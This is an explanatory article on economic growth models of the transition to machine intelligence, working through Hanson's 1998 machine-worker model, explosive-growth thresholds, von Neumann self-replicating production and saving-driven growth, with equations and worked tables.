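# Economic growth models of the transition to machine intelligence: how fast output would grow, and whether growth would stay local or spread

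## What growth models are, and the two questions put to them

A growth model is a small set of equations that tracks how much an economy produces from one year to the next. Economists use these models to work out why output rises, including how much of the rise comes from building more machines and how much from better technology. Nearly all of them rest on the rarely stated assumption that factories can produce machines but not workers. Since the 1990s, some economists and AI researchers have asked what the equations imply if that stopped being true, so that a machine could take over a person's job and firms could build as many of those machines as they could pay for. The work such machines do is called machine labour.

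Researchers have used models that include machine labour to study how fast output would grow, and whether the growth would stay with one project, firm or country, or spread to many. Output here means the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, which for a country is its gross domestic product (GDP).

### Origins

Economists worried about machines before they had equations for growth. The English economist David Ricardo once thought labour-saving machinery benefited every class, but he changed his mind in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. His counterexample is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. For one year the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine. The year after, he still makes his usual £2,000 profit, but the yearly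 product has dropped from £15,000 to £7,500. That leaves only £5,500 for wages, so more than half the work has gone. Ricardo did not want the state to discourage machinery. He expected cheaper goods and larger savings to bring back much of the demand for labour in time, and he pointed out that men are needed to make and work the machines.

The modern models drop that last remark. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted in 1960 that machines would soon be able to do all human work. Robin Hanson put machine workers into a growth model in 1998, and a larger literature followed in the 2010s. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) rewrote most of this literature in a common notation so that readers could compare the results. They found many routes to much faster growth, and they attribute the profession's lack of interest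 to a habit of studying only cases where long-run growth stays roughly constant. They do not assign probabilities to the routes.

### Growth rates, and where they stand in 2026

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, so an economy that makes 100 units one year and 103 the next has grown by 3%. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Growth is exponential when the rate stays the same, so that output doubles at equal intervals. It is super-exponential when the rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, such as 40 years, then 20, then 10.

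The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). At 3.1% a year, the world economy would double in about 23 years. The IMF expects the United States economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and at that rate it would double in about 30 years.

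Quarterly growth varies much more than this, so one strong quarter is poor evidence that the trend has changed. US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency had first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts the same series at 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025.

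The trend has long been steady in rich countries. US output per person, for example, has grown at a nearly constant average rate since 1820. But the growth rate of world output per person has clearly risen since 1500, as one country after another industrialised. Trammell and Korinek compare graphs of the two to make the point that constant growth belongs to particular countries in a particular period, though they do not trust either graph as a forecast.

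Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use 30% a year as the rate that would mark a break with past growth. They call this explosive growth. It is about ten times the present world rate and would double the economy in a little over two and a half years. Output must exceed its highest previous level by 30%, so a rebound from a disaster does not qualify.

### How the model works

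The core of a growth model is its production function, an equation that gives output from the quantities of the inputs and the level of technology. The usual inputs are labour and capital, where capital means produced things that help to produce more, such as factories, computers and robots. One common form, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output. The reasoning is that a second copy of every factory, with a second copy of its staff, ought to make as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%.

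A second equation describes saving. People consume most of what the economy makes and put the rest into new capital, so next year's capital is this year's capital plus the saving rate times output. (Capital also wears out, which the example below ignores. Wear would lower every growth rate in it.)

The table follows a country that starts with 100 workers and 300 units of capital. It makes 100 units of output a year and saves a fifth of that. In the first year it adds 20 units of capital, so capital grows by 6.7% and output by about 2%. The left half shows the country as its capital builds up. The right half shows the same country if it can add workers in step with capital, using one unit of output for each added worker.

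| Capital | Output, 100 workers throughout | Yearly growth | Output, workers added in step | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 2.0% | 100 | 5% |
| 600 | 123 | 1.2% | 200 | 5% |
| 1,200 | 152 | 0.8% | 400 | 5% |
| 2,400 | 187 | 0.5% | 800 | 5% |

On the left, the country saves a fifth of its output in both the first row and the last. But by the last row each worker has eight times as much equipment, so one more machine adds very little, which economists call diminishing returns. Labour has become the bottleneck, meaning an input or task that limits output because production needs it and nobody can expand it as fast as the rest.

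Real economies keep growing because improving technology makes each worker more effective. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that, in this framework, output per person and wages can rise together indefinitely only through that kind of improvement. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and technology makes each worker 2% more effective each year, output growth settles at about 3% a year, provided the country saves enough for capital to keep up. Saving more than that makes the country richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Workforce growth and the pace of invention set the limit, because firms can't order more workers to be made as they can with machines.

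### When firms can build the workers

The right side of the table does not have that limit. To double its economy, the country needs another 300 units of capital and 100 machine workers, which together cost 400 units. Its savings of 20 pay for a twentieth of that, so everything grows by 5%. A year later, savings are 21 and doubling costs 420, so growth is again 5%. The growth rate equals the saving rate times output per unit of accumulated stock, and it never falls because output and the stock grow in proportion.

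The country could grow even faster by changing its mix of workers and capital. At the start, another worker adds seven times as much output as another unit of capital and costs the same. If investors put their money where it added the most output, growth would settle just under 8%.

How fast output grows now depends on the price of a machine worker. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate this for the United States, with $70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers and the same exponents as above. They find that growth passes 30% a year once a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. With a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is about $15,000.

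They then estimate what the hardware would cost. When they wrote, a dollar spent on AI chips bought roughly 2 × 10^18 calculations a year. A common guess for the human brain is 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Dividing the second yearly figure by the first gives $15,000 again. The estimate therefore equals the threshold, but it depends on a guess about the brain that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a machine worker cost ten times as much, the same equations would give growth of about 6% a year, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country but is far below 30%. The calculation also assumes that software is as efficient as the brain and that machines can do everything the average worker does.

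All of this assumes fixed technology, so growth is fast but only exponential. If technology also improves, each unit of stock yields more output every year, so the growth rate rises and growth becomes super-exponential.

### How easily machines replace people

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how fully a machine can replace a worker. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because no discount on left shoes will make anyone buy more of them than right ones. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, so buyers take only the cheaper one. The Cobb–Douglas function has an elasticity of one.

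Trammell and Korinek cite estimates well below one for the current elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. An elasticity that low limits growth more than the case on the left side of the table, because output approaches a ceiling if capital accumulates while the number and skill of workers stay fixed.

Trammell and Korinek use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how much an elasticity above one changes the outcome. Suppose that building up capital could by itself sustain growth of 5% a year, while technology makes workers 2% more effective each year. With an elasticity below one, the economy grows at 2%, because it needs both inputs and the slower-growing one limits it, while with an elasticity above one it grows at 5%. Nordhaus looked for signs of such a shift, chiefly a rising growth rate and a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and concluded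 that on balance the evidence up to 2020 did not show one. World growth in 2026 would not pass his test for a rising growth rate either.

A single number for the whole economy also obscures what might limit growth. Jobs consist of many tasks, and the tasks that machines cannot yet do may become the new bottleneck. Land may also become a bottleneck, because nobody can manufacture it.

### What "local" can mean

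Most of the models in Trammell and Korinek's survey contain one economy and no rivals, so they are useful for studying how fast output would grow but much less so for whether growth would stay local or spread. Studying the spread of growth requires a model with at least a leader, which is ahead in AI, and a follower, which is behind. In a local transition, one project, firm or country pulls far ahead of all others, while in a distributed transition many actors advance together because improvements, inputs and goods pass between them. Which occurs depends in large part on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others by sale, copying, imitation or theft. Ricardo described how this usually happens. Whoever first uses a machine makes "great profits for a time", and then competition pushes the price of the product down to its cost as the machine comes into general use. Much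 of the disagreement about AI is over how long those profits would last.

It also matters which actor one has in mind. Growth could stay inside one country and still pass freely among fifty firms there.

People also use the word "local" to describe who makes the technical advances, where the goods are produced, and who owns the income. Imagine that a laboratory in California designs a machine worker, factories in Vietnam and Poland run a million copies, and pension funds in Norway, Canada and Japan own most of the laboratory's shares. Invention is then confined to one firm, but production takes place on two other continents and most of the profit goes to foreign pensioners. Even if one laboratory makes all the important discoveries, that does not settle where the factories will be or who will receive the income. Ricardo recognised that production and ownership can be in different places when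 he warned that a country which kept out machinery would drive its capital abroad. The owners would keep their profits, but the demand for labour would move with the machines.

Readers can make the same mistake with published figures. According to Fortune, the IMF reported in October 2026 that 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. This figure concerns only production, because GDP counts what a country produces within its borders, regardless of who owns the plant or invented the process. It also does not isolate the effect of AI, since the IMF attributes the shift partly to demand for AI equipment and partly to a wartime shock to energy supplies, which hit some countries much harder than others.

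## Hanson's 1998 model: when machines can be bought to do human jobs

On 30 September 1998 Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, announced a short paper on growth theory about machines that could replace people at work. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) concluded that growth could easily become ten times faster or more, and that wages could fall as fast as computer prices. In the full paper, retitled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he tried to explain with one set of equations why machines had mostly raised wages since Ricardo's day and why they might one day stop doing so.

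### The inputs

Hanson starts from the Cobb–Douglas function and divides the inputs into three:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M stands for ordinary computers, which help people do their jobs. K is all other capital, including education and training. L is labour, and the one unusual step in the model is to write it as a sum:

L = H + U

H is the work of people, and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to take a person's place. The model adds H and U together, which makes a machine worker and a human worker perfect substitutes. Ordinary computers still make people more productive.

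Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Much of a wage is a return on schooling and training, which the model counts under K, so the 0.25 for labour can be well below wages' share of income. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's later popular article in IEEE Spectrum, puts that share at about two-thirds in rich countries.

The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose such strong diminishing returns so that growth would settle at a steady rate, and he regarded the choice as conservative. The economy behaves as if the remaining 0.23 were the exponent on an input nobody can produce, such as land, and Trammell and Korinek restate the model that way.

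Output goes to consumption, to new K, or to new computers and machine workers, which both cost P per unit. P halves every two years, while the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology, A, by 1%. Hanson works with instantaneous rates, on which halving every two years is a fall of 34.7% a year. (His 45% growth rate is of the same kind. Over a full year it compounds to 57%.)

### When a machine worker is worth buying

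An investor who buys a computer today gives up the interest on the money, and also the chance to buy the same machine for less next year. The computer has to earn enough to cover both:

yearly earnings = (interest rate + rate of price fall) × P

If interest is 5% and machine prices are steady, a machine that costs $100,000 would need to earn $5,000 a year. If prices are falling at 34.7% a year, it must earn at a rate of $39,700 a year when new. Falling prices therefore make machines cheaper over time, but they also make buying one now a worse investment.

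A machine worker earns the going wage. While that wage is below $39,700, nobody buys one and U is zero. The gap narrows because wages rise with output per person, at 2.8% a year in Hanson's example, and the earnings needed to justify buying a machine fall at 34.7% a year. A machine worker that is a thousand times too expensive today would be worth buying in about 18 years.

Hanson treats machine workers as something firms could always have bought, but at a prohibitive price, so the transition doesn't require anyone to invent machine intelligence on a particular date. Trammell and Korinek add, in the 2025 revision of their survey, that prices don't strictly have to fall, since rising wages alone would eventually make such machines profitable. With Hanson's numbers and constant computer prices, though, rising wages would take about 500 years to close that thousandfold gap.

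Once firms start buying machine workers, they keep buying them until a machine worker earns as much as an ordinary computer, which costs the same. From then on, the wage follows the price of computers.

### From 4.3% to 45%

The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of technology plus the sum of each input's growth rate multiplied by its exponent.

Investors add to K until its return equals the interest rate. Hanson assumes that this rate is constant while growth is steady, and then K must grow exactly as fast as output, at g. Computers have to grow faster. Their earnings per unit fall at 34.7% a year along with their price, which happens only if their number grows at g + 34.7%. Before the switch, labour grows with the human population, at 1.5%. This gives

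g = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

Collecting the terms in g gives 0.48 × g = 2.07%, so g is 4.3%, and the economy doubles every 16 years. Ordinary computers have a tiny exponent, but they improve so quickly that they supply about 40% of the technical progress in that figure.

After the switch, labour consists almost entirely of machines and grows as computers do:

g = 1% + 0.25 × (g + 34.7%) + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

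Now 0.23 × g = 10.4%, and g is 45%. The economy doubles about every 18 months.

Between these lines, the weight on the rapid fall in computer prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27, because that fall makes labour cheaper as well. Feedback also increases, because extra output now pays for extra workers as well as extra equipment. Each percentage point of progress from outside produces 4.3 points of growth, up from 2.1.

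Hanson also tried exponents 20% higher, slowing the growth of general technology to keep growth before the switch the same. The doubling time after the switch then fell below six months. He defended such figures partly by extrapolating from earlier speed-ups in world growth, but this method predicted another speed-up around 2025, which has not happened.

### How much of the jump comes from falling prices

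Setting the fall in prices to zero separates the two sources of the 45%. The equation after the switch then becomes 0.23 × g = 1%, so growth is again 4.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of price fall, with Hanson's other numbers unchanged.

| Computer prices | Growth before the switch | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
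| Halve every 5 years | 3.4% | 21% | 3.4 years |
| Halve every 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% | 1.9 years |
| Halve every 2 years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 1.5 years |
| Halve every 1.7 years | 4.6% | 52% | 1.3 years |

In the first row, the ability to build workers raises growth by about half, from 2.9% to 4.3%, a useful but not explosive increase. The price fall accounts for the other 41 percentage points of Hanson's 45%. In his later article, Hanson suggested that being able to make and retire machine workers as needed "could easily double or quadruple growth rates", which is a larger increase than his own cautious numbers give.

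The first row also depends on the missing 0.23. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in the economy below 5%. If only 5% of production depended on things nobody can make, 1% technical progress would produce 20% growth after the switch, even if computer prices did not fall. They estimate that automation would raise steady growth more than tenfold in that case. A large jump therefore requires either machine workers that keep getting cheaper or an economy with almost no diminishing returns, and Hanson's example relies on the first.

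Hanson's price assumption has held up rather well for chips. The research group Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Erdil and Besiroglu used a slower estimate, with hardware prices halving roughly every 2.5 years. With these two rates, growth after the switch in Hanson's model would be between 37% and 52% a year.

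But a machine worker needs software as well as a chip, and many jobs also require a body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite industrial robots at around $100,000 each. If half of labour's 0.25 share went to parts whose price did not fall, growth after the switch would be about 26%.

Software may also improve faster than chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving problems from two mathematics tests fell 3.2-fold a year on one and 24.5-fold a year on the other. Even the slower rate would give growth of more than 140% in Hanson's formula. But using these rates in the formula would be rash, because they track the price of passing tests that models can already pass, and the cost of replacing a whole worker may fall at quite a different rate.

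### Jobs kept for people, and learning by doing

Some customers may insist on a human waiter or nurse, perhaps for status. Hanson represents this by giving human labor an exponent of 0.05 after the switch. The economy then doubles every 27 months, compared with every 18 months when machines take every job. Wages grow quickly because a slowly growing number of people share a fixed fraction of fast-growing output.

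Learning by doing has a much larger effect. Up to this point, technology improves at rates set outside the model. Hanson now lets general technology improve with the total amount the economy has ever produced, and lets computers get cheaper as experience with them accumulates. He chooses the strength of both effects so that growth before the switch is unchanged. For computers, this means each doubling of accumulated experience cuts the price by about 46%.

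With these settings, a very small amount of automation transforms the economy. If machines take over enough work to lower the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. Without learning by doing, the same change shortens it only to 14 years. At 0.24, the equation no longer has a steady solution. Faster growth brings more experience, which makes computers cheaper, which speeds up growth again, so the growth rate keeps rising.

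This sharp threshold is hard to interpret. It arises because Hanson attributes the entire historical fall in computer prices to experience, which puts the economy close to runaway growth even before machines replace anyone. If scientific advances made elsewhere caused much of that fall, the threshold would be further off. Hanson used fixed rates of progress for his main results so that nobody could attribute their dramatic growth to a peculiar feature of the model.

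### One job type after another

In the simple model, machines go from doing no human jobs to being equally able to do all of them. Hanson's more realistic version ranks all types of job by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over more of the ranking. His later article compares this to a rising sea, with gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing on the high ground.

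Hanson gives an example in which machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. For this to happen, the yearly cost of a computer must fall ninefold relative to output per person. One factor of three comes from people's advantage over machines, which Hanson assumes is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark as in the job at the 25% mark. The other comes from displaced workers crowding into the remaining jobs, which triples the number of people in each job type and makes human labour cheaper there. With computer prices falling at 34.7% a year and output per person growing at 22%, the ratio falls at about 57% a year, so a ninefold fall takes just under four years.

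The 22% is an assumption, roughly midway between the old growth rate and the new one, but the result doesn't depend on it very much. If output per person kept growing at its old 2.8%, the same transition would take about six years. Again, the main reason it is this fast is that computers keep getting cheaper. If computer prices stayed constant, the transition would take most of a century or longer.

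Long-run growth is the same as in the simple model, but extra terms slow it early in the transition and speed it up late. Hanson found that this growth also persists if only hardware, not software, gets cheaper quickly. However, he combines the job types with an elasticity of substitution of one. In models where jobs replace one another less easily, scarce human work can hold growth back more.

### Why wages rise first and fall later

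In the version with many job types, the human wage is proportional to output per person times the share of job types that people still do. Automation raises output per person but reduces that share.

When machines go from 1% to 2% of job types early on, the human share shrinks only from 99% to 98%, and almost any gain in output outweighs the loss. Later, going from 98% to 99% halves the human share. Wages therefore rise for a long time, as they have since the Industrial Revolution, and then fall. In the four-year example they are already falling, dropping by about a fifth while output per person more than doubles.

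Some workers gain and others lose along the way, which the average does not show. Hanson's article mentions that machine assembly in the car factories of the 1920s raised the pay of machinists and designers, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less.

After the switch is complete, a person can earn only as much as a machine doing the same job. Wages then halve every two years, in step with computer prices. A wage of $40,000 would fall to $1,250 in ten years, which is too little for a person to live on, though perhaps enough to cover a machine's running costs.

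That decline also depends on the assumed price fall. If computer prices stayed constant, wages would stop rising at the switch and stay level. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar result in a variant where technology improves equipment but not machine workers, with growth speeding up and wages stagnating. Wages can also fall because machines are numerous rather than cheap. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also treats human and machine labour as perfect substitutes in one case, where adding machines lowers both the wage and the machines' rental income.

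### The number of machines, and who owns them

If output grows by 45% a year while earnings per worker fall by 35%, the number of machine workers must be growing by 80% a year, doubling about every ten months. Hanson called the implications Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth keeps living standards down. The average "intelligence", human or machine, has less to consume every year even as total output grows.

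The supply of AI chips is already expanding at that pace. Trammell and Korinek report that computing capacity in Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Yet world output is growing at about 3%. In Hanson's terms, these chips still count mostly as ordinary computers, with an exponent of 0.02, so 80% more computing adds only 1.6 percentage points to growth. If the chips could fill any job, the exponent would be 0.27 and the same expansion would add over 21 points.

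The stock is also still small. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers, equal to about 6% of the US labour force, if software were as efficient as the brain.

Falling wages need not make people poor if they also earn income from capital, such as the machines. Suppose a household earns $60,000 in wages and $10,000 from capital when the switch happens, and its capital income then grows as fast as output.

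| Years after the switch | Wages | Income from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $24,600 | $54,600 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $60,600 | $75,600 |
| 10 | $1,900 | $903,000 | $905,000 |

The household has a bad few years and then becomes rich. A neighbour with the same job and no savings has $15,000 after four years and $1,900 after ten.

Hanson says the good outcome depends on people keeping a constant fraction of all capital. This is demanding because, to hold its share of a capital stock growing this fast, the household would have to reinvest most of its income from capital, so its spending would recover later than its income. With the preferences Hanson suggests and a discount rate of 2% a year, the equations imply that the world would invest about three-quarters of its output after the switch, up from a little over a third before. The model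 also assumes that the owners' property rights survive the change.

### What the simplifications do to the result

Hanson ignores wear and tear. Including it would delay the switch and lower the level of output, because owners who must replace worn-out machines need higher earnings from them. But neither wear nor a higher saving rate would change either growth formula. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which has constant returns, wear does slow growth. They estimate that if machines wore out at 30% a year, the saving rate needed for explosive growth would double to 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached.

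The assumption that firms can produce machines instantly is harder to accept. If a chip factory takes two years to build, an economy growing at 45% a year will be two and a half times as large by the time the factory opens. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. They concede that slow investment could still prevent explosive growth if it lagged far enough behind the rest of the economy. They cite the precedent of China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and once reached about 15%.

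Instant production also rules out shortages. In Hanson's equations, the rent on a computer can never exceed what its falling price justifies, because firms would immediately build more. Real suppliers can't expand that quickly, and rents sometimes rise. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17% to 21% from October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). An increase at one firm doesn't mean the decades-long fall in computing prices has reversed, and chips can deliver more for each dollar of purchase price even while rents rise. But such increases should be expected during a rush to buy machine workers, and they would slow the switch.

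Except in the learning-by-doing variant, Hanson assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy becomes and whoever does the research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objected that Hanson had not tried to model a machine smarter than any human, or to ask whether it could invent still smarter ones. The objection is fair, because U measures how much human work machines do, and nothing in the equations lets them do work that people could not. Hanson agreed that assuming a fixed rate of progress probably made his estimates too low. The estimates could also be too high, because growth would fall back towards 4.3% if chips stopped getting cheaper shortly after the switch.

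Land and energy never stop growth in this model. Diminishing returns slow it by the same amount however large the economy becomes. At 45% a year, output would be a hundred times larger after about ten years and five thousand times larger after nineteen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth's built-up area could expand by roughly a factor of a hundred. Trammell and Korinek put energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. If land and energy use kept pace with output, the growth Hanson describes could last only a decade or two. If land is also hard to replace with other inputs, its owners end up with nearly all the income, and wages fall towards zero.

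The model has a single economy, with one wage, one interest rate and one price at which anybody can buy a machine worker. Every improvement reaches every buyer as soon as it exists, so nobody can be ahead, and total output doesn't depend on where the machine workers are. Hanson did argue that growth would spread widely, but on grounds outside the model.

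## Factories and robots that build more of themselves: how fast they could double

In Hanson's 1998 model, machine workers have a price and firms can buy as many as they like. But building machines takes steel, chips, electricity and existing machines, and the speed at which new ones can be built limits growth, whatever their price. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this limit in a paper published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945.

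### Von Neumann's model

Von Neumann described an economy as a list of recipes. Each recipe turns some goods into others over one period, and every ingredient is a product of some recipe. He assumed that labour could expand without limit, which is unrealistic for people but a fair description of machine labour.

Suppose an economy has only two goods, robots and steel, and production uses them up as follows. (Using 0.2 robots per robot means that making five robots wears out one.)

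| To make | Robots used up | Steel used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 unit of steel | 0.1 | 0.2 |

An economy with 1 robot and 2 units of steel can make 2.5 robots and 5 units of steel in one period. Half of each input goes to making robots and half to making steel. The next period starts with 2.5 times as much of both goods, so the economy can grow by the same factor again. If a period lasts a year, everything doubles about every nine months.

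The maximum growth factor here is 2.5, because no other plan makes both goods keep growing faster than that. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, gives the general form. A is a table of the inputs each activity uses, B a table of what it produces, and x the scale at which each activity runs. The problem is to choose x so as to make α as large as possible while

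xᵀB ≥ α × xᵀA

The economy must produce at least α times as much of every good as it uses. α has a maximum if every good used in production is also produced by some activity, and no activity produces goods without using any.

To grow this fast, the economy has to reinvest everything and hold its goods in the right proportions. With 1 robot and 10 units of steel, the example economy would grow no faster than with 1 robot and 2 units, because both recipes use two units of steel per robot and the other eight would lie idle. Von Neumann's conditions give a surplus good a price of zero. At the right proportions, a robot is worth two units of steel, and either product sells for 2.5 times what its ingredients cost, so an investor's money grows by the same factor as the economy.

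If each unit of steel takes 0.4 robots to make instead of 0.1, the best mix becomes equal amounts of each good, and 3 robots with 3 units of steel make 5 of each. The growth factor falls to 1.67 and the doubling time rises to 16 months. After five years the economy is 13 times its starting size, compared with 98 times in the first case. Robot production slows too, even though each robot needs the same inputs as before, because robots contain steel and steel now takes more robots to make. Halving both inputs needed per robot would only partly make up for this, raising the growth factor to 2.29.

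### One good, and how much of it people save

The model becomes much simpler if one good serves for everything, so that a unit of output can become a meal, a factory or a robot. Then

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

where depreciation is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. The table sets it at 6%.

| Saving rate | Growth if a unit of capital makes 0.4 a year | Growth if it makes 0.8 a year |
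|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 60% | 18% | 42% |
| 100% | 34% | 74% |

In the middle column, saving 15% of output only replaces what wears out, and growth comes from saving beyond that. Doubling the saving rate from 20% to 40% makes growth five times as fast because the saving left for growth rises from 5% to 25% of output.

When capital includes the workers and nothing else is scarce, a country that saves more grows faster for as long as it keeps doing so. In the standard model and in Hanson's growth formula, higher saving doesn't raise long-run growth. The bottom row, where people consume nothing, corresponds to von Neumann's maximum. A real economy would fall further below that maximum the more of the proceeds people wanted to spend.

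### Hanson's two kinds of growth

Three months before he announced his paper on machine workers, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used people's willingness to save to explain why growth is slow and what could make it fast. He assumed that people discount the future by about 3% a year. They also expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, so they want a higher return when growth is faster. With the preferences he thought typical,

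required return = 3% + growth in consumption per person

So if investments pay 5%, consumption per person grows at 2%. The table applies the same rule to other returns, with the world population growing at 1.4% a year, as it was then.

| Return to investors | Growth per person | Total growth | Saving, as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 2.4% | 60% |
| 5% (the world in 1995) | 2% | 3.4% | 68% |
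| 10% | 7% | 8.4% | 84% |
| 20% | 17% | 18.4% | 92% |
| 50% | 47% | 48.4% | 97% |

Investors save only up to a limit because they receive only part of what their investments yield, for example when others copy an improvement for free. If they receive half, they will never use more than half of the world's capital to make more capital.

In the top rows, people save much more when the return rises slightly. When better technology creates more projects worth funding, people fund them and the return barely changes. Patience limits growth in this slow mode. In the bottom rows, people already save nearly as much as they ever will, so there is limited wealth to fund good projects, and both the return and growth can rise as technology improves.

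Hanson argued that a few spectacular inventions would not move the world from one growth mode to the other. Investors race to be first to exploit an attractive idea, and they start earlier and earlier until they expect only an ordinary return. The shift depends on the return from the worst project that anyone still funds. To raise that return, a technology has to improve almost every kind of investment, and bottlenecks make this difficult. He wrote that even free electricity generation would have little effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

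Hanson couldn't see any single technology doing this, but thought that all of them together might by about 2150. The evidence for that date is weak. He used his own equations to estimate past saving from past growth, got 13% of the ceiling in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, and extended the trend to 100%. The 1750 figure comes from two countries, and world growth in 2026, at about 3.1%, is no faster than the 3.4% he gave for 1995. The condition about breadth has held up better. Machine labour comes closer to meeting it than most technologies, since almost every investment needs labour.

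### Fernández-Villaverde's model: 11.7% or 2.2%

In a recent model, growth can depend heavily on saving even when the technology is the same. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reported the model's results from an excerpt on the blog Marginal Revolution. The original is probably *Saving for the Machines* (2026) by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. The National Bureau of Economic Research published it as a working paper on 2 November.

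In one simulation, automation raises growth to 11.7% a year if households choose how much to save. Growth is only 2.2% if they keep saving 23% of income, the simulation's benchmark for the United States in 2025. In the one-good equation with 5% depreciation, an economy that grows at 2.2% when it saves 23% would have to save about 53% to grow at 11.7%. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the simulation uses a richer model than that equation.

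Households save more mainly because automation raises capital's share of income, according to EconoTimes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) isolates this effect by giving each source of income its own fixed saving rate, an idea from the economist Nicholas Kaldor. Suppose people save 10% of wages and 50% of income from capital. If capital earns 35% of all income, the economy saves 24% of its income. If automation raises capital's share to 90%, the economy saves 46%, with the same two saving rates.

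The real yield on ten-year bonds also jumps in Fernández-Villaverde's simulation, from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation arrives. Under Hanson's rule, those returns would correspond to growth per person of 2.1% and 10.6%, so the two models give roughly the same relationship between growth and returns. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds was 2.77% on 20 October 2026, so bond investors were evidently not preparing for anything like this.

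Much of the extra saving comes at a time when many people are worse off. In the benchmark calculation, households living hand to mouth lose the equivalent of two-fifths to two-thirds of their consumption. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that keeping their consumption on trend for a while would cost at most a fifth of GDP. Growth would not suffer if owners of capital paid for this by consuming less, but if they paid the whole amount by investing less, growth in the one-good economy in the middle column above would fall by 8 percentage points.

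### How fast real industry could copy itself

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated how fast physical production could double in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to start by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that need no people could then copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar based this last estimate on experience curves, which track how production gets cheaper as total output accumulates, and on comparisons with living things. It is much more speculative than the one-year estimate, for which industrial data exist.

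In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used those data to calculate von Neumann's maximum for the United States. He started from government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, then added the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. This gives a recipe for every industry. If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the whole system could double in about 14 months.

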